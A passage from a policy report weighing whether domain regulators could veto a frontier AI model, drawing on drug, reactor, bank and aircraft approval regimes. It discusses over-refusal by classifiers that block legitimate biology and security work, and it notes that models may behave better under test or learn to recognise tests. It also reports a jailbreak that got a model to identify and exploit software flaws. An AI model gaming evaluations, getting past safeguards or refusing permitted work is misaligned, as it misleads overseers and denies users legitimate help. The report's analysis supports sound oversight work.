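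4. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA then aims to decide within ten months, or six if the drug has priority. The regulations in the eCFR, the online federal rulebook, set a basic period of 180 days that can be extended.
5. The FDA approves the drug for the uses on its label, or sends the company a letter explaining why it cannot.

A drug company has to make the case for approval. Under the regulations published by GPO (2012), the FDA can refuse a drug if there is too little information to tell whether it is safe, or if it lacks "substantial evidence" of its claimed effect from well-controlled studies.

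In fiscal year 2025, the median time from application to approval was about 12 months for standard drugs and 8 months for priority ones, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. Those medians leave out drugs the agency never approved. They also leave out the trials, which Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, identify as the main cost of this kind of regulation.

When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, the decision is often not final, because the company can gather more evidence and apply again. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that the agency's drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, 39 of them on the first attempt, and sent 19 refusal letters about 18 novel drugs.

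After approving a drug, the FDA can still require further trials or new warnings. Under the Act reproduced in SSA's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), it can also withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case for the drug's safety or effectiveness. According to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973), the law directs the agency to withdraw approval when substantial evidence of effectiveness is lacking. But companies are less diligent once they are selling a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they owed.

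### A power reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a particular company to run a particular reactor design at a particular site. The company can apply first for a permit to build and later for a licence to operate, or apply for one combined licence. A company can also get a standard design approved separately, so that later applicants don't have to defend it again.

The applicant submits a safety analysis that covers the equipment, the site's geology, possible accidents, security and emergency plans. In it, the applicant estimates how likely chains of failures are to damage the reactor core. The NRC's benchmark is less than one such accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. NRC staff review the analysis, an independent committee of experts advises on it, and the commissioners hold a hearing. The legal standard is "adequate protection" of public health and safety,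 along with national security.

The operator of Georgia's Vogtle plant applied for a combined licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. Before the operator could load fuel, the NRC also had to find that each finished reactor met criteria written into the licence. It made that finding for the first reactor in August 2022.

Reviews have since become faster. The NRC approved a small reactor design from NuScale in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application. That month President Trump ordered the NRC to adopt an 18-month limit for decisions on building and operating new reactors.

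A reactor licence lasts up to 40 years and can be renewed. NRC inspectors work full-time at operating plants, and the commission can order a reactor to shut down. The operator can change the plant without the NRC's prior approval only if the change meets certain conditions, including that it does not more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or create the possibility of a new kind of accident.

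### A bank charter

When the OCC grants a national bank charter, it approves a company and the people who will run it. The organisers submit a business plan with at least three years of financial projections, the backgrounds of the proposed directors and managers, and evidence that they can raise enough capital.

The OCC asks whether a proposed bank's managers are competent, its capital suits its plan, it can reasonably expect to become profitable, and it will operate safely. The answers are forecasts, since the bank has no record to test. The OCC aims to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application. Erebor, a bank aimed at technology companies, applied in June 2025 and received preliminary approval in October. After preliminary approval, a bank must still raise its capital and meet other conditions before it opens. To take insured deposits, it also needs approval from the Federal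 Deposit Insurance Corporation.

The OCC examines a bank every 12 to 18 months rather than approving each loan or each new version of the bank's software. It can remove the bank's managers, close the bank, or order it to stop an unsafe practice. A new bank usually also needs the OCC's agreement before departing significantly from its business plan. This regime is the closest of the three to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating the AI developer as a company.

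### What makes these vetoes workable

A veto is easier to use well when the product stays the same, has a stated use, and has measurable effects. It also helps if the same agency considers both the product's dangers and its benefits.

| Condition | New drug | Power reactor | National bank | Tern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product | The same active ingredient in every dose | One design at one site, with rules for changes | No, so examiners keep coming back | The developer updates it often, and others can retrain published weights |
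| Stated use | The uses on the label | Generating power | The business plan | None |
| Measurable outcomes | Symptoms, side effects and deaths | Estimated chance of core damage | Capital and losses | Possible for some hacking skills, much harder for an epidemic or a market panic |
| One agency considers risk and benefit | Yes, mostly for the same patients | Mainly risk | Partly | Not if the agency covers only one field |

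No existing regime meets all four conditions perfectly. For example, doctors can legally prescribe a drug for uses that aren't on its label. But the FDA has at least seen evidence about one use, and the drug's effects on the liver are likely to be similar whatever it is prescribed for. By contrast, testing how well Tern summarises medical notes would reveal almost nothing about its ability to attack a power company.

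A model can also gain abilities after approval when someone connects it to new tools. Suppose a regulator approves Tern in January, and in March another company connects it to software that controls laboratory equipment. Tern's weights are the same, but it can now carry out experiments it could previously only describe. Even careful tests in January might have missed this.

The NRC is an example of an agency that mainly considers risk. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the commission may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to add to its mission statement that it should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. A banking regulator with a veto over Tern might need a similar instruction, though most of Tern's benefits are outside banking.

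### Carpenter and Ezell's analysis

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, wrote a history of the FDA's power over drugs. He and Carson Ezell stress that approval regulation combines mandatory testing with a veto, and that each strengthens the other. The regulator can insist on good tests because the firm needs its permission, and the test results give the regulator a basis for its decision.

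Drug companies also have a long-term incentive to behave well. New drugs are usually more profitable than old ones, so even a rich company wants the FDA to trust it when it submits its next application. The same incentive could apply to AI developers, because they release new models often and earn much of their money from the latest ones.

Other features fit badly. Carpenter and Ezell first argue that it is hard to say what a regulator has approved, because developers, customers and outsiders can all modify a model, and it isn't clear when a modified model becomes a new product. This affects evidence as well as jurisdiction. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If thousands of companies use differently modified versions of Tern, a failure in one may be weak evidence about the others.

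A failed drug can also sit on a shelf without endangering many people, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. A veto at release would miss some of this danger. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or the data centres that host them.

The second difficulty is deep uncertainty. Drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for and can estimate their probability from trials. Reviewers of an AI model might be able to list the possible harms without knowing how likely each one is, which economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, or they might not be able to list the harms at all.

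Red-teaming tends to cover dangers that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than afterwards. But Carpenter and Ezell don't think regulators should block a model whenever someone can imagine a disaster, since that would mean blocking every model.

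The third difficulty is that the risks can spread. A drug's side effects mostly harm the people who take it, but a model released in one country could be used to attack hospitals in another. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement on minimum standards matters far more for AI than for medicines.

Finally, a regulator has to know what firms are doing, and AI developers face nothing comparable to bank supervision. Bank supervisors receive hundreds or thousands of indicators about each institution every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

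Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but they suggest starting with lighter rules, such as registering models and reporting incidents, and learning from them. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let officials act against bad drugs on the market but gave them no veto over new ones. Better trials and statistics helped make the later veto workable. Drug regulators also learned to use early signs, such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. An AI regulator might find similar early signs of dangerous ability.

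One objection is that drug regulation improved partly in response to disasters. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning may be a poor plan if society cannot easily recover from the first disaster. Since their paper appeared in 2024, the government has begun work on a classified benchmark for hacking ability. That could make testing a model for this one danger more like testing a drug for liver damage, but it would not detect harms that nobody has thought to measure.

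### A more hopeful proposal

*Certified Safe* cites a draft of Carpenter and Ezell's paper but is more optimistic. It proposes a scheme based on the practice of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A new federal AI regulator would control any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the developer would need approval at several stages.

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, its security measures and the abilities it expects the model to have at each stage. The regulator must approve this before training begins.
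2. During training, the developer tests saved versions against those predictions. If the model turns out to be much more capable than expected, the regulator can demand better security or pause the training.
3. Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer write a *certification basis*, a list of requirements that the finished model must meet, and plan tests for each one.
4. After training, the developer runs the tests. The regulator gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of them.
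5. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that says where and how the developer may offer it. Any other deployment is illegal.

This deals with several of Carpenter and Ezell's concerns. The first gate comes early enough to guard against theft. Approval covers only specified conditions, so the regulator does not have to decide whether Tern is safe for every possible use.

*Certified Safe* proposes that a developer who retrains an approved model to fix a problem should notify the regulator and repeat some of the tests while the model remains available. Aviation regulators can also adapt their requirements to unfamiliar products, as the FAA did when it added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380.

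But the aircraft comparison is weakest at the most important step, which is writing the safety requirements. The FAA can require a twin-engine plane to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at a certain point after take-off. *Certified Safe* doesn't supply a comparable list of requirements for AI, and it rates writing one as a "deep" challenge that needs much more work. It gives the same rating to proving that a model meets each requirement, preventing unauthorised deployment, keeping the computing threshold useful, and protecting America's lead in AI. These are five of the twelve practical challenges it rates.

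The regulator would also have to watch for cheating. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. *Certified Safe* suggests that the regulator keep some tests secret and observe others as they take place. This could catch a dishonest developer, but might not catch a model that had learned by itself to recognise tests.

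The scheme has one regulator, so it doesn't propose domain vetoes, but domain agencies could write parts of the certification basis. For example, a biosecurity agency could limit how much Tern may help with dangerous viruses, and a bank supervisor could require a trading test. If each agency could insist on its own requirement, that requirement would be a binding condition.

### What the FDA's experience shows about delay

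Veto power can do harm by delaying products that the regulator eventually approves. Critics of the FDA have argued for decades that patients die waiting for good drugs.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used trends from before the 1962 law to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it. The actual number was less than half of his prediction. He estimated that the law's net cost to patients equaled a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs. But the number of new drugs fell in other countries too, so a comparison over time within the United States probably overstates how much of the decline the law caused.

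The FDA used the fees companies paid under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 to hire more reviewers, and it agreed to meet deadlines. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) found that first reviews between 2001 and 2010 took a median of 303 days at the FDA, 366 at its European counterpart and 352 in Canada. In 2025, 32 of the 46 novel drugs that the FDA's drug centre approved reached the American market before any other.

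Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they also estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons had cost a maximum of about 56,000 years of life. This suggests that speeding up reviews was worthwhile, though the method misses harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

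Other studies found signs that safety had suffered. Frank and colleagues (2014), in *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval*, followed 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009. They estimated that about 27 of every 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market for safety reasons within 16 years of approval, compared with 21 of every 100 approved earlier. However, the FDA may also have become more willing to issue warnings, and the newer drugs may have been inherently riskier.

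Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) avoided part of this problem in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* by comparing drugs reviewed under the same law. Drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also challenged the data, and difficult cases may take longer to review, which would put more of them close to the deadline. Still, the result is a good reason to worry about rushed reviews.

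The new reviewers and the deadlines arrived together, so these studies cannot show how much each contributed. But extra reviewers can shorten a queue without making reviews less thorough, while a deadline alone may just lead reviewers to check less. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA collected $1.458 billion in drug fees and had the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff working on human drug review. Executive Order 14409 gives officials up to 30 days with a covered model, and without comparable funding their review could well be superficial.

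A 12-month review would also be a much bigger problem for Tern than for a drug, because a new medicine may be useful for decades, while Tern could be out of date before its review ended. An FDA pilot programme that aims to review some priority drugs in one to two months is closer to the speed AI would require. But its first approval helped to relaunch an existing antibiotic, a much more familiar product than a new frontier model.

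A veto doesn't guarantee good evidence, either. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and published research for studies of AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. One reason is that a company can often get a device cleared by showing that it resembles an earlier one. AI Now's argument that market control produces knowledge therefore depends on what evidence the regulator requires for approval.

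### Which features carry over to AI

The most useful feature of drug approval to copy is the rule that a company must produce evidence before it can sell. A regulator could ask for such evidence at each stage of Tern's release.

The NRC's rule on changes would help with updates. Tern's developer could make routine improvements freely, but would need permission if tests showed more than a small increase in a dangerous ability. The regulator would also have to limit the total increase, or the developer could reach a dangerous level through many small updates. The rule would not cover tools that other people attached to the model or changes they made to its weights.

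Bank supervision works even though banks keep changing, because examiners keep returning. An AI regulator could likewise keep re-examining Tern while it ran only on the developer's computers, and could order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. If the developer published the weights, the regulator would have to base its approval almost entirely on tests done beforehand.

The FDA's central judgement is whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. A regulator could judge a medical device built on Tern that way, but not Tern as a whole. For the model itself, a regulator could find only that a particular version, with particular tools and safeguards, stayed below set limits in the tests it was given. A result above the limit on a good test of hacking ability might be enough to justify blocking a model. A bank supervisor worried about a market panic would have a much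 weaker basis for a veto, because nobody yet has a reliable way to test for that risk.

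## Whether a refusal can be confined to one domain of a model's abilities

A biosecurity agency that vetoed Tern because of its skill with viruses would also keep it from credit analysts and from hospitals that wanted to repair their software, even though the agency has no objection to those uses. The agency could avoid most of this damage if the developer could turn off Tern's help with viruses and release everything else.

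Developers already come close to confining refusals to one domain in models they run as a service. The restrictions seem hard to get past, but they also stop a lot of legitimate research. Most of them disappear once a developer publishes the weights.

### How developers restrict an ability

A developer can keep a model from learning a dangerous subject by filtering the training data, but this has to happen before training. If an agency first saw Tern a month before its release, the agency could get a filtered version only by having the developer train a new model.

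Other methods leave the knowledge in the model and control who can use it. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests. The developer can also run *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. The service may then pass a blocked request to a weaker model so the user still gets an answer. The developer can also give vetted customers a version with fewer restrictions.

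An agency that could set binding conditions, as some agencies can for hydropower licences, could require any of these methods instead of refusing the whole model.

### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic used three of these methods when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The two models differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive on Mythos (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

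Fable's classifiers block most biology research and high-risk hacking tasks, such as writing code that exploits a flaw. Older models answer the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. A bank analyst using Fable might never notice the restrictions.

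Domain-specific refusals seem to have little effect on a model's performance outside the restricted fields. Anthropic reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%. It attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic explains in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it vets applicants for Mythos through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, which it developed with the US government. Access can also depend on the task. Pogorelec notes that business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos through a product that scans code for flaws.

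OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected institutions. It says in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that it considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls, and admits that its standard safeguards can hinder beneficial research.

Vetting matters because the restricted abilities are valuable. Mowshowitz cites an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

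Passing requests to an older model limits only the abilities that the new model adds. When Fable 5 launched, CyberScoop observed that Opus 4.8 would still give users impressive, though not unique, hacking abilities. This fallback might satisfy an agency that judged marginal risk, but an agency that judged the service's absolute risk would also have to object to the older model.

### How well the safeguards hold

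Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, after the export-control order had taken it offline. The jailbreak that Amazon reported had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, and that several weaker models could find the same flaws.

The 99% figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a new one. A *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be more worrying. SecurityWeek reported that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for one before Fable 5's launch and found none.

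Anthropic says that the federal testing centre also examined the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. But the company had an obvious interest in getting its model back on the market, and even Anthropic thinks a completely resistant model is probably impossible.

How much this matters depends on the field. Getting past a refusal once could be enough for someone making a pathogen, so a biosecurity agency could reasonably demand stronger evidence that refusals hold than a banking regulator would for a restriction on financial advice.

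### How much legitimate work they stop

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, because this makes it less likely that a dangerous one will get through. It calls this a safety margin.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay the whole release by weeks or months. This let people in other fields use the model. Anthropic had, in effect, confined a biosecurity refusal to biology without any agency ordering it to.

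In August Anthropic narrowed the restriction, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now use Fable to understand their lab results, for example. But the service still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the company conceded that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet rely on it.

Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity, letting users look for software flaws but still not letting them have the model write exploits. Anthropic expected its cyber safeguards to interrupt programmers about 60% less often. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and that blocks fell more in cybersecurity than in biology.

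Anthropic gives no starting rate with these percentages, so they show improvement but not how often the model wrongly refuses. *BioTIER* (2026), an independent test, can measure that with 542 biology prompts that experts wrote and sorted by risk. Some are so dangerous that a model should refuse everyone, some are suitable only for verified researchers, and the rest are harmless or borderline. A good model for the general public would refuse all prompts in the first two groups and answer all those in the third.

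The biosecurity organisation SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. The table shows results for two models, taken from its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

| Model | Date in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign or borderline prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | October 29 | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | November 5 | About 99% | 56.7% |
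| xAI's Grok 4.7 | Early October | 88.5% | About 97–99% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | Early November | About 80% | About 97–99% |

Opus 5.5 launched with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, so its results are a rough guide to Fable's. It refused nearly all the hazardous prompts, but in November it still failed to answer more than four in ten of the legitimate ones. That failure rate is probably much lower for everyday health questions, because the test includes many prompts close to the boundary between legitimate and hazardous. Grok answered almost all of the legitimate prompts, but also about a fifth of the hazardous ones.

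Agencies would therefore still disagree over a refusal confined to one domain. A biosecurity agency would want a wide safety margin in biology, while a health regulator would want vaccine researchers to get answers. But hospitals and banks could keep using the model for other work during the dispute.

The results also changed within weeks, without a new model. SecureBio attributes the changes to the safeguards around the models, which developers can adjust at any time. An agency that approved Tern because of its biology classifier would also have to approve the classifier and keep testing it.

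A regulator would also need to require developers to disclose such restrictions. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic secretly limited how well Fable 5 could help with AI research, then dropped the policy after researchers and developers objected. If users don't know about a restriction, they can't tell the regulator that it is stopping legitimate work.

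### Which dangers a classifier can separate

Some of domain regulators' concerns fit easily into a classifier's rules. In July, Anthropic published a list of the cyber requests that Fable 5 should block. It includes sabotage of power and water systems and medical devices. It also includes security tests of industrial control systems and of the networks that banks use to pay each other. Professionals run such tests legitimately, but the tests look much like real attacks. FERC or a bank supervisor could ask a developer to add or tighten a rule on such a list.

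Many useful and harmful tasks require the same ability. A hospital repairing a security flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to find it first. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A classifier often can't determine from a request who sent it or why, so Anthropic relies on giving access to vetted users for much of this work.

A classifier would also do little to prevent a market panic, because each copy of Tern could receive an ordinary instruction to sell shares. Rules on how banks use Tern would address that danger better.

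### Why downloadable weights change the answer

Classifiers, weaker replacement models and customer checks all run on the developer's computers, so they don't come with the weights. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can weaken them by retraining the model. If the developer published Tern's weights with all of the model's knowledge of viruses intact, the biosecurity agency would have to assume that some users would recover the full ability.

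Filtering the training data is more promising, because the published model never learns the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing text about biology that could help with weapons as well as with medicine. The filtered models did as well as others on general tasks but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They still did poorly after further training meant to restore that knowledge, which ran for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

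That resistance is impressive, but a richer or more patient attacker could train for longer. The test also measured knowledge, which is only part of what someone needs to make a weapon.

Later research is broadly encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering pretraining data takes orders of magnitude more computing to undo. One of the studies it cites, by Rathi and Radford, found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), far fewer than frontier models have.

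Evidence from models trained on genetic sequences is less reassuring. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Other researchers found that further training could improve some of the abilities the developers had hoped to limit. The protein-model paper notes that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering, so their result doesn't show that the filtering failed completely.

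Filtering would also be harder to use against hacking than against biological weapons. A developer can remove specialised virology and still have a good general assistant, but much of the skill needed to find a software flaw is ordinary programming skill, which customers want.

Even when filtering succeeds, it also takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers. The same paper describes another training technique that could produce two models, one with the sensitive ability for trusted users and one without it. Tern's developer could then publish the weights of the restricted version and keep the other on its own computers. That would be safer than publishing a single model with removable safeguards, but the developer would have to plan for it before training.

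Competitors can also copy a model's abilities through a restricted service. They can use thousands of fake accounts to collect the model's answers, then train their own model on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic warns that competitors could then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards, and it has made Fable 5.1 harder to copy.

A biosecurity agency could accept Tern's public service with a strict biology classifier and still refuse to let the developer publish the unfiltered weights. Bank analysts could use the service, but a bank could not run Tern on its own computers because of a danger unrelated to banking.

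### StarLink maize

In 1998 the EPA approved a genetically modified maize called StarLink for animal feed and industrial use, but not for human food. The plant made an insect-killing protein, Cry9C, that withstood heat and broke down slowly in simulated digestion, as some food allergens do. The EPA did not have enough evidence to rule out that it could cause allergies.

Aventis, the company responsible for StarLink by 2000, was supposed to ensure that farmers grew it away from other maize and kept it out of food. In September 2000, a coalition of environmental and consumer groups announced that a laboratory had found traces of StarLink in taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells, and food companies eventually recalled around 300 products.

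Farmers had planted StarLink on less than half a percent of America's maize land that year. But grain from many farms mixes in storage and in mills, and pollen drifts into neighbouring fields. Some farmers also said nobody had told them about the restriction.

Aventis gave up its registration for StarLink in October 2000, and the Department of Agriculture bought contaminated seed to keep it out of the next crop. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested blood from people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that Cry9C had caused them, though it could not rule this out. In March 2001 the EPA said it would no longer approve such crops for feed alone. Millers kept testing grain for StarLink for years.

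Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the restriction has the same weakness as the one on StarLink corn, because it depends on people the developer does not control. Aventis had to rely on farmers and grain merchants, but a developer that runs its model as a service can enforce the restriction itself.

The comparison understates the problem. StarLink got into food by accident, while criminals will deliberately try to get past an AI model's restrictions. Maize is also much easier to get rid of than software, because people and animals eat the grain and the company can stop selling the seed, but copies of a model's weights can last indefinitely.

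The EPA could stop granting approvals limited to one use without much harm because farmers had plenty of other maize to plant. An AI regulator that copied this rule would have to approve Tern for every domain or reject it entirely.

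## Whether domain regulators have the access, staff and tests to judge a model

If a biosecurity agency allowed Tern's release on condition that its biology safeguards worked, the agency would need access to the model to check them, people who know how to test it, and tests whose results are relevant to real harm. In 2026, even some bank supervisors, who have more money than most domain regulators, had trouble getting access.

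### The Federal Reserve's wait for Mythos

On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the big Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting in Washington. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the cyber risks of Anthropic's Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Officials also encouraged the banks to use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems. By April 10, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos as US Urges* (2026).

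The officials who gave the warning were behind the banks in getting access to Mythos. A week later, Semafor reported that the Treasury was still seeking access. The Fed went at least three months without the model, according to International Business Times' *The Fed Sought Early Access To Anthropic's Mythos To Address Its Capabilities* (2026), which credits CNBC for the story. Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, told lawmakers in July that the Fed had been asking for Mythos and other frontier models. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said.

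It isn't clear who kept the Fed waiting. Anthropic chose its first partners, but White House officials were soon negotiating access for civilian agencies. British banks also still lacked access six weeks after the model first caused concern. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to let them try it and that the delay seemed to come from "the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*.

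Access varied among other American agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Commerce Department's testing centre reportedly had access too, but CISA, which helps defend banks and power plants, did not. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that CISA got full access in June, but that the White House had not yet told it how to use the model.

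The OCC was running its own trial of Mythos by May 19, according to the Miami Herald's *Wall Street watchdogs pause some cyber exams after Mythos shock*, so the Fed's problem did not extend to every bank supervisor. The two agencies examine some of the same banking groups, but no published rule explained why they were treated differently.

The episode is weaker evidence about release decisions than it first appears, because Warsh wanted Mythos so that the Fed could find weaknesses in its own systems and those connected to them, not so that it could judge whether Anthropic should release the model. If the Fed had received the same access as JPMorgan, it could have repaired its software, but to use a veto well it would also have needed the developer's test records, a version without safeguards, and enough time before the launch.

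### What financial supervisors did instead

Supervisors mostly used the powers they already had over banks. In May the Fed and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest American banks. The pause gave the banks time to fix the flaws Mythos had exposed and the supervisors time to learn about the technology. People familiar with the decision, cited in a news agency story in the Miami Herald, said examiners were still working with the banks on cyber issues.

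In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026) on May 1, its head of supervision was still asking which parts of the existing guidance on banks' models should apply to AI, and how to treat AI tools that banks buy from outside suppliers.

On April 29, Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), emailed technology and risk chiefs at banks and insurers to warn that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". Reuters obtained the email under access-to-information law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). The email also listed sound practices, but officials blacked out parts of the email, so the public can't see everything OSFI recommended.

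In Britain, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement in May on what firms should do. Bailey (2026) later wrote to Parliament that the Bank was working to include AI in its cyber stress tests, with more weight on attacks that disrupt many firms at once. The Bank was also considering whether critical services should have a stand-in system that could provide a minimum service after an attack.

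The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors dangers to the EU's whole financial system, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June. On July 7 it published a formal warning, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The European Central Bank wrote to the heads of large banks the same day, according to an ESRB text on the Banque de France's website. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reports that the ESRB also worried that most leading AI companies are outside the EU and called for more European expertise.

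By October, three American regulators, including the Fed, were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI and could control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter. In November, Fed staff were planning for outcomes ranging from an economic boom to attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026).

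None of these bodies appears to have asked for the power to block a model. Bailey came closest in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (2026), where he wrote that the Bank had called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before wider deployment.

A veto might not have suited these banking supervisors anyway. Bailey told Parliament that some restriction on access was an important part of managing the risk. But the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) listed "differing access to AI capabilities" as one reason cyber risks had increased. Supervisors wanted to keep Mythos away from criminals and get it sooner to the banks they supervised. A staged release could do both, while a veto would have left the banks without it.

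### Who would run the tests

Several agencies that might test Tern have been losing staff. By April 2026 CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million, according to Axios. In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, though it said the cuts would not affect drug and device reviewers. The Fed planned to shrink its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026, to around 350 people. That total excludes most Fed examiners, who work for its regional banks.

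These figures don't show how many people at each agency can test a frontier model, but the number is probably small. An FDA reviewer skilled at judging clinical trials may not know how to get around a classifier.

The United States already has a way for agencies to share testers. In November 2024 the federal testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce and took the chair. Its first members were:

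- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the Department of Health and Human Services, including the National Institutes of Health.

The taskforce's members agreed to contribute specialists and equipment, develop tests together and run joint exercises. Its subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, as well as critical infrastructure. The taskforce is the closest thing in Washington to a joint testing team for domain agencies, but the list of founding members included no bank supervisor and didn't mention the FDA or FERC.

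Membership of the taskforce gives an agency no power over a release. The taskforce has published little about its work, so outsiders can't tell whether a biologist from the National Institutes of Health has ever changed the centre's view of a model. The centre's budget is also small.

Britain combines central testers with domain regulators in a similar way. Bailey wrote that the Bank draws on the AI Security Institute for knowledge of models and on the National Cyber Security Centre for intelligence about threats. The Bank then works out what their findings mean for payments and lending. It doesn't need its own AI laboratory for this, but it depends on the other two bodies to test the right things.

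Regulators could also hire outside experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money.

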